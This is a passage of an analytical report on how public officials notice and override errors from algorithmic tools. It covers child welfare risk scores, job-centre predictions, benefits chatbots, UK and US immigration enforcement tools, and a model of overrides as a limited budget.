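The best evidence on how officials notice wrong results comes from an accident, because no agency could ethically test its staff by showing them false scores about real children. Call workers at a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether to send a report of child maltreatment for investigation ("screen it in") or not ("screen it out"). In August 2016 the county gave them a statistical risk score produced by the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. Some of the scores turned out to be wrong, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines what the call workers did with them.

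The tool uses administrative records to estimate how likely each child is to be placed outside the home and how likely someone is to report the family again. It converts both estimates into scores from 1 to 20 and displays only the highest score of any child in the report. If a child's placement score is 18 or more, the tool also labels the report a "mandatory screen-in". The call worker can still screen out the report, but only with a supervisor's approval.

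A technical fault made some database queries return zero when the true value was higher, so the calculation could omit part of a family's history with the agency. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores from corrected data and compared the score that the call worker saw for each report with the one that the tool should have displayed. The two were usually equal or close. Some differences had other causes, since records change as a case develops and a different adult may be identified as the perpetrator.

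Among reports with similar displayed scores, call workers screened in a different share when the score was wrong than when it was right. The shares would have been the same if workers had simply followed the score.

| Reports compared | Share screened in |
|---|---|
| Displayed score of 11–15, which was too low | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, which was correct or too high | Around 30% |
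| All reports labelled mandatory | 66% |
| Reports labelled mandatory by mistake | 57% |

The call workers were especially good at recognising serious cases. Among reports that should have had the mandatory label, they screened in about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low. They were not as good at correcting scores that were too high, and a clear difference appeared only in the top band. An uncorrected high score can mean an unnecessary investigation, which frightens call workers less than missing a case of abuse but is no less frightening for the family.

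Call workers ignoring the tool can't explain these results, because the reports they chose to screen in changed after it was introduced. The overall share they screened in stayed at about 45 percent, but the share rose from 58 to 71 percent among reports that met the mandatory threshold on the recalculated score.

Some evidence also suggests that the corrections were sound. After a report is screened in, a social worker visits the family and decides whether to open a case. In the 11–15 band, social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated reports whose scores had been too low, compared with 15 percent of the others.

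The last row of the table probably overstates how often call workers recognised a wrong result. They screened out 43 percent of the reports that the tool had labelled mandatory by mistake, so most of those reports still led to an investigation. But they also screened out 34 percent of all reports with the label, for reasons that could include a recent investigation of the same family. They would presumably have screened out some of the mistaken ones for the same reasons. The difference of nine percentage points is better evidence that they recognised errors, and it is fairly modest.

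De-Arteaga and colleagues discussed the results with county staff and identified several likely reasons for the corrections. Call workers had heard the allegation themselves. They could also open the administrative records, which still showed the family's correct history, and had time to inspect them. They had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the records without it. Because the study examined past decisions, it could not separate these influences or show whether recruits who have always worked with a score would do as well.

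The call workers may not have noticed the fault. A worker who read the file, decided that the family needed a visit and gave the score little weight would have produced the same pattern without suspecting a fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the call workers might have discovered it if the tool had displayed the data behind each score, so the workers seem to have corrected individual cases without realising that the system was broken.

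The fault was also easy to catch, because the tool had wrong inputs and officials could find the right ones on another screen. Allegheny provides much weaker evidence on whether officials can recognise when the model misjudges a family even though all the data are correct.

### When caseworkers see the score last

The Allegheny data record decisions but not the reasoning behind them. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) instead uses verbatim transcripts of meetings in which teams of caseworkers screened reports of maltreatment. Douglas County, Colorado, videotaped the meetings, and the 41 usable recordings cover 207 reports.

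The county randomly gave some teams access to a statistical risk score from 1 to 20, which predicted whether the child would be removed from home within two years. The model used 460 variables drawn from past contact with child welfare and public benefits, but did not use the new report. A team discussed the family's history and the allegation and reached an initial view before opening the score. The process took about 12 minutes per report on average.

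When the score matched the team's view, the caseworkers said so and moved on. Eiermann and colleagues found no instance of anyone questioning a matching score. This seriously weakens the check, because nobody questions a wrong score when the officials have made the same mistake.

Caseworkers had little use for scores in the middle of the range. One called a 12 "a very neutral number". They had to decide whether to investigate, and nobody had told them whether a 12 was high enough. The screen also displayed the share of children removed from home at each score, from under 5 percent for scores below 9 to 35 percent for a score of 20. A team could have picked a percentage above which it would investigate, but the caseworkers discussed only the score.

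Caseworkers discussed surprising scores the most, and usually attributed them to the tool's limitations instead of reconsidering their decision. They thought the tool lacked context and gave too much weight to history or to particular facts, such as a parent's drinking. In two cases, teams knew something relevant that the score may have missed. One team screened out a report with a score of 19 because the concerns about drug or alcohol use were old and the agency had already investigated them. Another thought a score was too high because it counted allegations against a biological parent, when the child was staying with a new step-parent.

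Other explanations rested on a misunderstanding of the tool. Caseworkers expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, but the tool's data did not include criminal records. They had all received three hours of training, which covered the kinds of data used but not the technical details, and some admitted that they had not read the materials. Caseworkers who know this little about a tool can easily see that a score looks odd, but are less able to tell whether it is wrong.

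The score changed only two decisions. In one, a score of 16 led a team to reconsider a report of physical abuse that it had planned to screen out. In the other, a score of 20 prompted caseworkers to contact colleagues already handling an open report about the same child. Eiermann and colleagues also found no statistical association between scores and screening decisions, although a sample of this size could easily miss a moderate effect.

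The caseworkers opened the score as instructed, sometimes made a game of guessing it, and did not see it as a threat to their authority. They trusted their procedure and rarely found a reason in the score to depart from it, but they were not resisting the score on principle.

The transcripts don't show whether the caseworkers were right to disagree. If caseworkers can explain every surprising score, they can defend a bad decision as easily as a good one. The meetings also took place soon after the tool arrived, in a single county, and the participants knew researchers would watch them.

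Call workers in Allegheny changed their behaviour considerably more than those in Douglas. The two counties differed in many ways, but two differences in procedure probably contributed. Allegheny required a supervisor's approval to screen out the cases with the highest scores, while Douglas asked for an initial decision before anyone saw the score. Deciding first helps officials form their own view, which they need to notice an error. But they may then defend that view and dismiss a correct warning.

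### Job centres with a poor prediction

Caseworkers in a Swiss experiment had no good way of knowing that the predictions were nearly useless. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) reports on the public employment service of the canton of Fribourg, which used a statistical model to predict how long each newly registered job seeker would stay unemployed. The canton wanted caseworkers to identify people at risk of long-term unemployment and help them early.

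The sample consists of 3,183 job seekers and 86 caseworkers from October 2013 to February 2014. After a first meeting with a job seeker, the caseworker answered questions about the person, and the answers fed into the model. The caseworker was also asked to estimate how long the person would be unemployed. In a randomly chosen half of the cases, the caseworker then saw the model's prediction.

The model looked promising when the canton calibrated it, but in the field its predictions explained less than 1 percent of the variation in how long people were unemployed. The caseworkers' own estimates explained 3.3 percent. Both underestimated how long people would be unemployed, the model by 65 days on average and the caseworkers by 82. Still, about 60 percent of the predictions would have moved the caseworker's estimate in the right direction, perhaps because a longer estimate was so often more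 accurate. Ignoring every prediction would have lost a little useful information.

Caseworkers did not know how precise the model was, and they could learn this only slowly from experience, because they had to wait months to see how long someone stayed unemployed. The problem is worse in child welfare. If a call worker wrongly screens out a report, nobody investigates, and officials may discover the mistake only if someone reports the family again.

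About three months after the first meeting, caseworkers gave a second estimate in 1,174 of the cases. Those who had seen a prediction revised their estimates only slightly more than those who had not. By then they had also learned from the job seeker's progress, so it is hard to isolate the prediction's effect.

Caseworkers' behaviour changed more clearly, and in the opposite direction to the canton's plan. When the model predicted a short spell of unemployment, they were more likely to hold a second meeting within a month. They did not give similar extra attention to people with long predicted spells. Arni and Körtner suggest that a prediction gives supervisors a benchmark, so a caseworker looks bad when someone with a short prediction stays unemployed. The results fit this explanation, but the experiment did not test it by varying what supervisors could see.

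Whatever their motive, the caseworkers acted on the predictions even though these had hardly changed their minds. An agency can't assume that staff who act on an automated result have checked it and agree with it.

### Automation bias and selective adherence

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of omission, the official fails to act because the system raised no alarm, for instance by screening out an endangered child because the risk score was low. In an error of commission, the official acts on a false alarm. De-Arteaga and colleagues contrast automation bias with algorithm aversion, in which people ignore a useful tool after seeing it make mistakes.

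Whether officials are more prone to automation bias or algorithm aversion may depend on the task. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that researchers have mostly studied automation bias in cockpits, hospitals and control rooms, where a person could in principle find the right answer, and algorithm aversion in forecasts of human behaviour, where every forecaster makes mistakes. If the pattern carries over to public agencies, officials will tend to trust a benefits calculator too much and a risk score too little.

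Green's review of earlier evidence, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), found that people are typically wrong about when to depart from algorithmic advice. The Allegheny call workers are an exception, plausibly because they had access to the original records.

People may also show selective adherence, which means following advice when it fits a stereotype and discounting it otherwise. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for both automation bias and selective adherence in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants assessed teachers with the help of a performance prediction that contradicted other evidence about each teacher. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert.

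In both the first experiment, with 605 participants, and the second, with 904, people did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. The second also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the advice came from the algorithm or the expert.

The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no automation bias, but it did not replicate the selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the civil servants were unusually alert to discrimination because the experiment took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. That is plausible, but civil servants may differ from the earlier participants in other ways. It is therefore unclear whether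 officials are prone to selective adherence.

The experiments on automation bias compared trust in an algorithm with trust in a human expert and found no greater deference to the algorithm. Participants could still have followed both too readily.

Dutch police officers behaved much like the Colorado caseworkers. In *‘Just like I thought’* (2023), officers using a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their professional judgement. Such officers can correct a faulty recommendation that seems wrong to them, but will probably accept one that repeats their own prejudice.

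More recent experiments have found that people defer to AI in some conditions. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, labelled as either human or AI-generated. When the score was too harsh, the experts' corrected marks remained 22 percent further from the objective rating under the AI label than under the human one. The label made no clear difference when the score was too lenient. The experts could see the student's work, so access to the evidence helps only if people are willing to rely on it.

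Training may help officials reject incorrect advice without helping them accept correct advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy followed incorrect algorithmic advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9 percent for the general public. But both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice, and the cadets' training and experience did not seem to make them less reluctant to follow correct advice. If an agency trains its staff only to be suspicious, they may miss fewer errors but also reverse more correct results.

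### Answers and summaries written by AI

Large language models give officials a written answer instead of a number. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested how caseworkers handle wrong answers from these models. The participants were 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help people with benefits but do not decide their claims. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules for food stamps, a US programme that helps poor households buy groceries.

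A control group of 31 caseworkers worked without help, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had chosen in advance which suggestions would be wrong, so that each caseworker's chatbot was between 53 and 100 percent accurate. Setting the accuracy in this way makes the results less dependent on how good chatbots were in 2025.

The control group answered 49 percent of the questions correctly, while caseworkers with a chatbot that was at least 96 percent accurate answered 76 percent correctly. But on easy questions, which caseworkers could usually answer alone, a wrong suggestion reduced their accuracy by about two-thirds. Only four easy questions appeared with a wrong suggestion, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

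The caseworkers could not tell how accurate the chatbot was. Their estimates had a correlation of just 0.04 with its true accuracy. They reported following about 70 percent of its suggestions, and how often they agreed did not depend on the chatbot's quality. They also rejected many correct answers, so those with a perfect chatbot scored only 65 percent on hard questions. Years of experience made little difference.

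Gosciak and colleagues asked the caseworkers not to consult search engines or other tools, which probably made errors harder to catch. The caseworkers could check the chatbot's answers only against their own memory, whereas the Allegheny call workers had the records. A caseworker with a policy manual and enough time might do better than the experiment suggests, but one with a queue of clients might not consult the manual.

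AI-written summaries add a difficulty because officials may read them instead of the file. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) used language models to track the progress of cases through the notes of a large Canadian child welfare agency. The models could flag progress towards a family's goals but missed developments that took social work judgement to recognise, which were the ones practitioners most wanted help with. One of the models was Llama 3.1, released in 2024, and current models would probably miss less.

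Moon and colleagues tested the models but did not test whether caseworkers would notice what the models had missed. Omissions are probably harder to catch than false statements. If a summary says that a father has moved out, a caseworker who met him at the house last week will know this is wrong. But nothing on the page looks wrong if the summary leaves out a neighbour's worried phone call. The caseworker would have to remember the call or read the original notes, which the summary was meant to replace.

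### How far explanations help

There is little evidence that adding an explanation to a score helps officials catch errors. In the Dutch police experiment, explanations had no effect on officers' trust in the recommendations. Trust is only an indirect measure of this, since a useful explanation should increase trust in correct recommendations and reduce it in wrong ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on Facebook's news feed in which explanations helped people understand how the system worked but did not help them judge whether its output was correct.

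The Allegheny tool gave no explanations, and De-Arteaga and colleagues see two ways explanations might have changed the result. If the tool had displayed its inputs, a call worker might have noticed a zero where a family had a long history. Alternatively, the worker might have trusted the convenient list of inputs and never opened the records that contained the correct information. The study could not test which would have happened.

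The content of an explanation probably matters more than whether there is one. An official with the file open can see in seconds if "Previous reports: 0" is wrong. "Family history contributed most to this score" sounds more informative, but it would look just as convincing if the history were wrong. Explanations that show the input values, as the first one does, would have been useful in Allegheny. They would help less with errors in which every input is correct, because the official then has to know something that the model doesn't take into account.

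The equivalent for a chatbot is a verbatim quotation from the policy manual, which lets a caseworker check whether the rule supports the answer. Gosciak and colleagues recommend exploring such quotations and are studying whether they improve accuracy. They are more doubtful about general warnings that a chatbot may be wrong, because these have had limited success elsewhere and can also make people distrust correct answers. But quotations only help if caseworkers read them, and almost 37 percent of the caseworkers in the experiment failed a demanding test of whether they were reading the instructions carefully.

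## What it costs an official to disagree with the system

Challenging an automated result usually takes an official more effort than letting it stand. The official may have to pick a reason from a list, write an explanation, get a supervisor's approval or update a second database while other cases wait. If the case later goes badly, an official who overrode the result may also be easier to blame than one who followed it. Each of these burdens may be small, but officials face them again with every result they doubt.

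### Accepting and rejecting recommendations in IPIC

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to suggest which people its immigration enforcement staff should act on and what they should do next. IPIC applies fixed rules to immigration records and does not learn from past cases. The Home Office piloted it in 2016 and began testing a live version in October 2018.

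The campaign group Privacy International spent a year making freedom of information requests before it received redacted manuals for IPIC. *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025), the group's complaint to the UK's data protection and freedom of information regulator, describes the manuals. According to the complaint, IPIC has separate sets of rules for different kinds of work. Some are for preparing to remove people from the country or tracing people who have absconded. Others select cases to share with departments that may then charge someone for hospital treatment or stop their benefits.

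Under the rules for preparing removals, a recommendation goes through four steps:

1. A manager sets up a working group for one kind of action and assigns caseworkers to it.
2. A caseworker opens the recommendation and sees information about the person's documents, family, vulnerability and any barriers to removal, such as a pending asylum claim. The caseworker should also check the Home Office's main casework databases.
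3. The caseworker accepts the recommendation, rejects it or puts it on hold.
4. For a limited time, the caseworker can still change that choice.

The three choices in step 3 require different amounts of work.

| | Accept | Reject | Put on hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | None | Chosen from a menu, with an optional box for details | Chosen from a menu that includes escalation to a manager |
| Time to change the choice | 5 days | 20 days | No limit |
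| Further work | Enter the action in the casework system | Update other systems so that IPIC does not recommend the person again | Accept or reject later |

All the sets of rules Privacy International examined require officials to give a reason for rejecting the system's recommendation, but not for accepting it. Privacy International calls this difference and the unequal time limits "design nudges".

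A caseworker who disagrees with the system must choose a reason from a menu, but the removals manual allows them to choose "reason not listed" and leave the text box empty. Only the rules for sharing cases with other departments appear to require a written explanation when no listed reason fits. Having to choose a menu item will hardly stop a caseworker from rejecting a man's removal if they find that he lodged a human rights claim yesterday. The menu probably matters more in doubtful cases, such as when a caseworker has a vague worry about someone's mental health that no item may describe. Caseworkers must also give a reason when they ask a manager for help, so accepting is the only choice they never have to explain.

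The manuals don't make clear which choice takes longer overall. Rejecting a recommendation means updating other databases, but accepting one also creates work. For example, a caseworker who accepts that someone should report to the Home Office digitally must then set this up. Staff have four times as long to change a rejection to an acceptance as to do the reverse, though the Home Office may allow less time to change an acceptance because waiting delays the recommended action.

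### The Home Office's reply

In an earlier dispute over which documents it had to disclose, the Home Office defended IPIC by saying that a member of staff considers every recommendation, that it encourages staff to reject inappropriate ones, and that it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting them (ICO, *Decision notice*, 2024). It added that accepting a recommendation doesn't trigger the action, because staff still have to enter it in another system.

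The ICO accepted this explanation. But the case was about whether the Home Office could withhold information, so the regulator did not need to examine how carefully caseworkers review recommendations.

Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* argues that "punishing targets and casework backlogs" push officials towards agreeing with the system. This is compatible with the Home Office's denial, because a target for the number of cases completed would favour whichever answer is quicker, even if nobody set a target for acceptances. However, the article gives no figures for such targets, so the pressure it describes is plausible but not measured.

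One instruction in the manuals could work like a soft limit on rejections. Under the rules for sharing cases with other departments, managers check a sample of both accepted and rejected cases, and should tell the team responsible for IPIC if "too many cases have been rejected". Privacy International found no indication of how many that is. The instruction is sensible, because many rejections may mean that a rule is faulty, but a caseworker who knows about it could reasonably conclude that rejections attract attention. The complaint mentions no matching instruction for too many acceptances, although a caseworker who accepts everything may not be reading the files.

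The Home Office's own evaluation found that caseworkers accepted more recommendations under IPIC than under the previous system. This may be because the recommendations were better, because the screen made acceptance easier, or both. An evaluator would have to check a sample of accepted cases for mistakes to find out which. The evaluation also found that caseworkers chose "not listed" disproportionately often as their reason for rejecting a case, and it recommended changing the menu of reasons. These caseworkers had done the extra work of giving a reason without telling the Home Office much about what was wrong.

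### Sign-off for leniency in the electronic monitoring tool

The Home Office made it harder for officials to disagree with another rule-based system, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, which it introduced in November 2022. It covered people on immigration bail whom the government wanted to deport, usually after a criminal conviction. They wore GPS ankle tags, and caseworkers reviewed their monitoring every three months.

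The caseworker entered a reference number, and the software filled in details such as the person's sentence. It also generated a "harm score", which set the minimum time the person had to wear the ankle tag. Under the published policy, someone with a six-year sentence would probably score at least 400 out of 600. That score meant about 12 months with the tag, then 30 months with a handheld tracker that scans the person's fingerprint several times a day.

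The caseworker then answered questions about vulnerability, missed appointments, flat batteries and attempts to tamper with the tag. The system recommended keeping the ankle tag if the result was red and using the handheld tracker if it was green. The caseworker could accept or reject the recommendation, but Privacy International found no way for them to change the harm score.

Moving someone to the handheld tracker required more approval than keeping the tag. A caseworker who thought that a person's vulnerability justified the move had to confirm that a sufficiently senior official had requested it. An authorising officer then had to approve the move and could send it back. When the caseworker kept the tag, the training materials mention only a report with the outcome of the quality check and any feedback. Caseworkers therefore needed a colleague's consent to go against a red result, but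 apparently not a green one. Allegheny County's child welfare hotline had a similar imbalance, since call workers needed a supervisor's approval to screen out the reports with the highest scores.

This imbalance is defensible because someone dangerous may disappear if the Home Office loosens monitoring by mistake, so a second opinion is worth some delay. But when a busy caseworker decides that a justified move to looser monitoring is too much trouble, the person wearing the tag stays under stricter monitoring than they should.

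The tool offered no recommendation to end monitoring, although the training materials told caseworkers to consider doing so. It also drafted the review, including the words "I have decided it is proportionate for X to be transitioned", so a caseworker who agreed with the tool had reasons ready to sign. Privacy International found no equivalent form for ending monitoring, so a caseworker who favoured that presumably had to write the reasons from scratch.

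From 22 May to 14 August 2023, the Home Office carried out 1,768 reviews and ended monitoring in 0.9 percent of them, or about 16. Privacy International treats this as a sign of deficient human review. The evidence is weak, because the law requires the Home Office to monitor people in this group unless doing so would breach their human rights or be impractical, so even careful officials might rarely end monitoring. The figure also doesn't cover disagreements about which device someone should use. But it suggests that officials could end monitoring even though the tool never recommended it.

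The unit's working conditions may have discouraged extra effort. *An inspection of the global positioning system GPS electronic monitoring* (2022) described hard-working staff held back by slow recruitment, a lack of training and more legal challenges than the Home Office had expected. The inspection took place several months before the tool arrived, so it can't show how staff used it. Still, in a short-staffed unit, time spent seeking approval for one person leaves less time for others.

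### The complaint and its present status

Privacy International filed its complaint about both tools on 18 August 2025. It argues, among other things, that human review may be so superficial that some decisions are in effect fully automated. Whether they are fully automated in law depends on what counts as meaningful human involvement. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reported that the regulator was investigating, and that the group wanted an enforcement notice to stop the Home Office from processing personal data with the tools. Privacy International's page on the case, *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, lists no decision.

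It is unclear whether the Home Office still uses the monitoring tool. It says it stopped in August 2023 because there was too little evidence that the tool made the work more efficient. Privacy International disputes this, citing a May 2024 letter in which the Home Office told a man's solicitors that staff had entered his details into "a support tool". But the letter describes an earlier review, and the date is hidden in the public version of the complaint. If the review took place before August 2023, the letter is consistent with the Home Office's account. The Home Office's bail policy of January 2025 still said that staff may have access to such a tool.

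An earlier complaint by the group led the regulator to issue an enforcement notice over the GPS tagging of people who had arrived by small boat or other irregular routes. According to Privacy International's *Analysis of the Disclosures following the ICO Enforcement Notice on GPS Tagging*, that practice has ended, but the Home Office can still access the location data it collected.

### When every release is an override

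In the United States, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) made it harder for officers to be lenient by changing what its software could recommend. Its Risk Classification Assessment, a rule-based scoring tool that ICE introduced nationally in 2013, estimated whether an immigrant was likely to abscond or endanger the public, then recommended detention or release. Officers could depart from the recommendation. In 2018 the Reuters journalists Mica Rosenberg and Reade Levinson reported that ICE had altered the tool in 2017 so that it no longer recommended release.

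After ICE's change, officers still had the formal power to release people. But to release a low-risk person, they now had to override the software, whereas before they could agree with it. The British monitoring tool had the same effect on any caseworker who wanted to end monitoring.

The New York Civil Liberties Union and the Bronx Defenders, which sued ICE in 2020, found that ICE's New York office released about 47 percent of people rated low-risk between 2013 and June 2017. Over the next two years or so, it released about 3 percent. The software alone can't explain the fall, because the Trump administration was also demanding more detention. Officers under those orders might have refused release whatever the software recommended. But with the altered tool, they didn't have to override a recommendation to carry out the new policy.

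A federal judge ordered the New York office in March 2020 to return to individual decisions about release. National policy later moved further towards detention. In July 2025, ICE told its staff to treat people who had entered the country without inspection as subject to mandatory detention, which leaves little role for a risk score. Immigrants have challenged this policy in court.

### Polish job centres and the fear of blame

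Poland's job centres had a more conventional system, in which staff could override any result but almost never did. From 2014, a clerk asked each unemployed person a set of questions, and a computer used fixed scoring rules to assign one of three profiles, which determined what help the person could get. People in the third profile, classed as furthest from work, had access to few of the usual programmes.

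The government presented the profile as advice that a clerk could change. Jędrzej Niklas, who had studied the system for the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, wrote in 2019 that clerks had questioned fewer than 1 in 100 results. He gave three reasons: they lacked time to consider the details, feared repercussions from their supervisors, and believed the process was objective.

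A rate this low doesn't alone prove that clerks were afraid to disagree. They would also have changed few profiles if nearly all the profiles had been right, though a short questionnaire is unlikely to predict people's prospects that accurately. Some clerks may have adjusted the questionnaire answers instead of overriding the profile, so the rate may understate how often they disagreed.

In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled that the government needed a basis in statute, not just a ministerial regulation, to collect personal data for profiling. The government abolished the system the following year. The ruling was not about clerks' reluctance to intervene, so Poland ended the profiling without testing whether a better override procedure would have helped.

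The fear that Niklas describes is understandable, because a clerk who changes a profile has to defend a personal judgement if someone complains, instead of pointing to the computer. Officials who follow the computer can still end up in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, where they take the blame for a result they had little control over. But they share the mistake with everyone else who relied on the system.

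Blame also affects which results officials are willing to change. If an immigration officer overrides a recommendation to detain someone and that person commits a serious crime, the officer may have to explain the decision to a supervisor or the press. Needlessly detaining a harmless person may cause no comparable scandal. Fear of blame would then discourage officers from overriding recommendations to detain, but not recommendations to release. In a benefits office where overpayments attract the most criticism, the same fear would make officials slow to correct results that are too harsh.

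### Overrides as a limited budget

When an official can make only a few overrides, each one leaves fewer for later cases, even if it takes no effort to make. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) treats overrides as a budget that an official uses up over time. The limit might come from scarce housing, the official's time or supervisors' patience.

Their model has T periods, and the official has a budget of K overrides. In each period two households arrive, and the official can give only one of them a place, for example in supported housing. By default, the place goes to the household that is worse off. An override gives it to the other household, which makes sense only if that household would benefit more.

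Let I₁ be the improvement in the worse-off household's welfare if it gets the place, and I₂ the improvement for the other household. The gain from an override is

Δ = max(0, I₂ − I₁).

If the worse-off household would also benefit more, the gain is zero and the official has no reason to override. The official can see the gain in the current period but doesn't know what will happen in later periods.

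Now let W(n, k) be the total gain that an official can expect from k overrides with n periods left, if they use them as well as possible. An official who overrides now gets Δ and goes on with one override fewer, for a total of Δ + W(n − 1, k − 1). An official who leaves the default in place expects W(n − 1, k). Overriding is therefore better when

Δ > W(n − 1, k) − W(n − 1, k − 1).

The right-hand side is the value of saving the override for later. When the two sides are equal, the choice makes no difference.

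In this example, an official has three periods and one override. Each household's improvement follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, so small improvements are common and large ones rare. The two households are equally likely to benefit more, so the gain is zero half the time. When the gain is positive, it also follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. The chance that it exceeds x is therefore ½e⁻ˣ.

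The solution works backwards from the end:

1. In the last period, there is nothing to save the override for, so the threshold is 0. The official overrides whenever the gain is positive, which happens with probability 0.50. The expected gain is also 0.50.
2. With two periods left, saving the override is worth 0.50, so this is the threshold. The gain exceeds it with probability ½e^(−0.50), or about 0.30.
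3. With three periods left, the threshold is what the override is worth at the start of step 2. The official can always get 0.50 by waiting. With probability 0.30 the current gain is higher, and on average it is then higher by 1. The threshold is therefore 0.50 + 0.30 × 1, or about 0.80, and the gain exceeds it with probability ½e^(−0.80), or about 0.22.

| Periods left | Threshold | Chance of overriding, if the override is still unused |
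|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

An official who follows this rule leaves many defaults in place despite knowing that an override would do more good. In the first period, the official does this in 55 percent of the cases where an override would be better. There is also a 27 percent chance that the official never uses the override. An auditor who looked only at the decisions might wrongly conclude that the official had agreed with most of the results.

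The limit on overrides reduces the expected benefit even for an official who uses them perfectly. That official's expected total gain is about 1.03, compared with 1.50 if there were no limit. An official who overrides at the first opportunity can expect 0.88. If the limit exists because there are too few flats, the agency can't simply remove it. But if officials are rationing overrides because they expect a supervisor to object to too many, the agency is unnecessarily losing nearly a third of the possible benefit.

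Pokharel and colleagues also prove that the chance of overriding doesn't depend on the overall size of the gains. If every gain were ten times as large, the benefit of overriding now and the value of waiting would both rise tenfold. The chance does depend on how the gains are distributed. An official should wait for the rare exceptional case when most gains are modest and a few are enormous, but has less reason to wait when gains are more alike. In a simulation with 20 periods and five overrides, officials facing occasional enormous gains made most of their overrides near the end, while those facing more uniform gains spread them almost evenly.

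The model assumes a strict limit on overrides and an official who can measure the gain exactly. In practice, a caseworker usually has only a rough idea of how much a family would benefit, and supervisors don't stop tolerating overrides after a fixed number. The exact thresholds are therefore less useful than the general point that a limit on future overrides makes officials accept results today that they believe are wrong.

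### What the St. Louis data can show

Pokharel and colleagues compared their model with records of homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers placed households either in an emergency shelter or in transitional housing, which is scarcer and offers more support. They used their own judgement and had no scoring tool to override.

The researchers therefore had to reconstruct a default. They trained a short decision tree, which sorts cases by a few yes-or-no questions, to predict each placement from 34 facts about the household. They counted an override whenever the actual placement differed from the prediction. They called it an "upgrade" if the household was placed in transitional housing when the tree predicted a shelter, and "rationing" if the reverse happened.

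Overrides varied with the space available. When about four more households than usual had left transitional housing in the previous week, the odds of rationing were 19 percent lower. The odds of an upgrade were 10 percent higher, but this result was only marginally significant. When about six more households than usual had left the shelters, the odds of rationing were 16 percent higher and the odds of an upgrade 16 percent lower.

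The odds of an override also varied by day and month. They were 24 percent higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday. They were lower in most other months than in October, when the federal financial year begins, and 41 percent lower in December.

These patterns are consistent with officials managing a budget, but they don't prove that they did. Caseworkers may simply have filled whatever beds were free. Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that the data can't distinguish their model from the general idea that scarcity affects how officials use discretion. The Monday peak may have arisen because families with unusual problems waited over the weekend for a decision. The records also don't show how much a household would have gained from a different placement, and the model depends on that gain.

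Because the researchers reconstructed the default, they would count an ordinary decision as an override if a caseworker followed an unwritten rule that the tree missed. Their estimates changed little when they used simpler or more complex trees, which is reassuring, but no tree can recover a rule based on facts missing from the records. In addition, the caseworkers in the data chose between two services for one household, while the official in the model chooses between two households for one place.

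The calendar results don't fit the model especially well either. Pokharel and colleagues link early overrides to fairly uniform gains. But in their two-period examples, the official overrides only slightly more often in the first period, and only when the gains are almost identical. A Monday peak as large as the one in St. Louis probably needs another explanation, such as staffing or the mix of cases.

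The data also cannot show how much requiring a reason or a supervisor's approval discourages disagreement, because the caseworkers did not see an automated result. A direct test would randomly vary these requirements and check whether officials changed fewer wrong results when the requirements applied.

### The case for requiring reasons

Even if having to give reasons discourages overrides, an agency that stopped asking for them would learn very little from its staff. According to the removals manual, the Home Office collects reasons for rejection to find faults in IPIC's rules and data. Forty rejections without reasons would show only that something was wrong, but if the caseworkers report that the tool missed a recent asylum claim, someone can fix the rule.

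Requiring written reasons for overrides can also deter bias, because an official can't openly give a client's race or manner as the reason. Riley (2024) cites evidence in *Overriding (In)justice* that when American judges depart from pretrial risk recommendations, they more often do so in favour of white defendants. A biased official can usually think of a respectable reason, so one explanation proves little. But an auditor who has many explanations can check whether officials accept the same excuse from some groups and not from others.

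Requiring a little effort to override the system may also improve decisions, because an official who has to give a reason may realise they don't have one. This helps if officials tend to override too readily, but makes things worse if they already let too many errors pass.

When officials must justify an override in writing, they may act on their disagreement informally instead, as in Virginia. Pretrial officers there use a rule-based tool that adds up points for risk factors and recommends whether to release or detain a defendant. They may override the recommendation, but must justify this in writing to the court. Riley interviewed 48 people involved in the process, mostly these officers and their supervisors, and many of the pretrial staff acknowledged informally influencing the tool's inputs or outputs. For instance, defendants count as employed if they work at least 20 hours a week, and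 one officer was willing to include work off the books because he thought the question was really about how people structured their time.

That reading of the rule may be sensible, but the court sees only an ordinary score. Riley doesn't show that officers act informally to avoid writing a justification, and the officers also had moral, political and professional motives. Still, officers who act informally don't have to explain themselves to the court, so a heavier duty to give reasons would make acting informally more attractive.

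### Requiring reasons for agreement too

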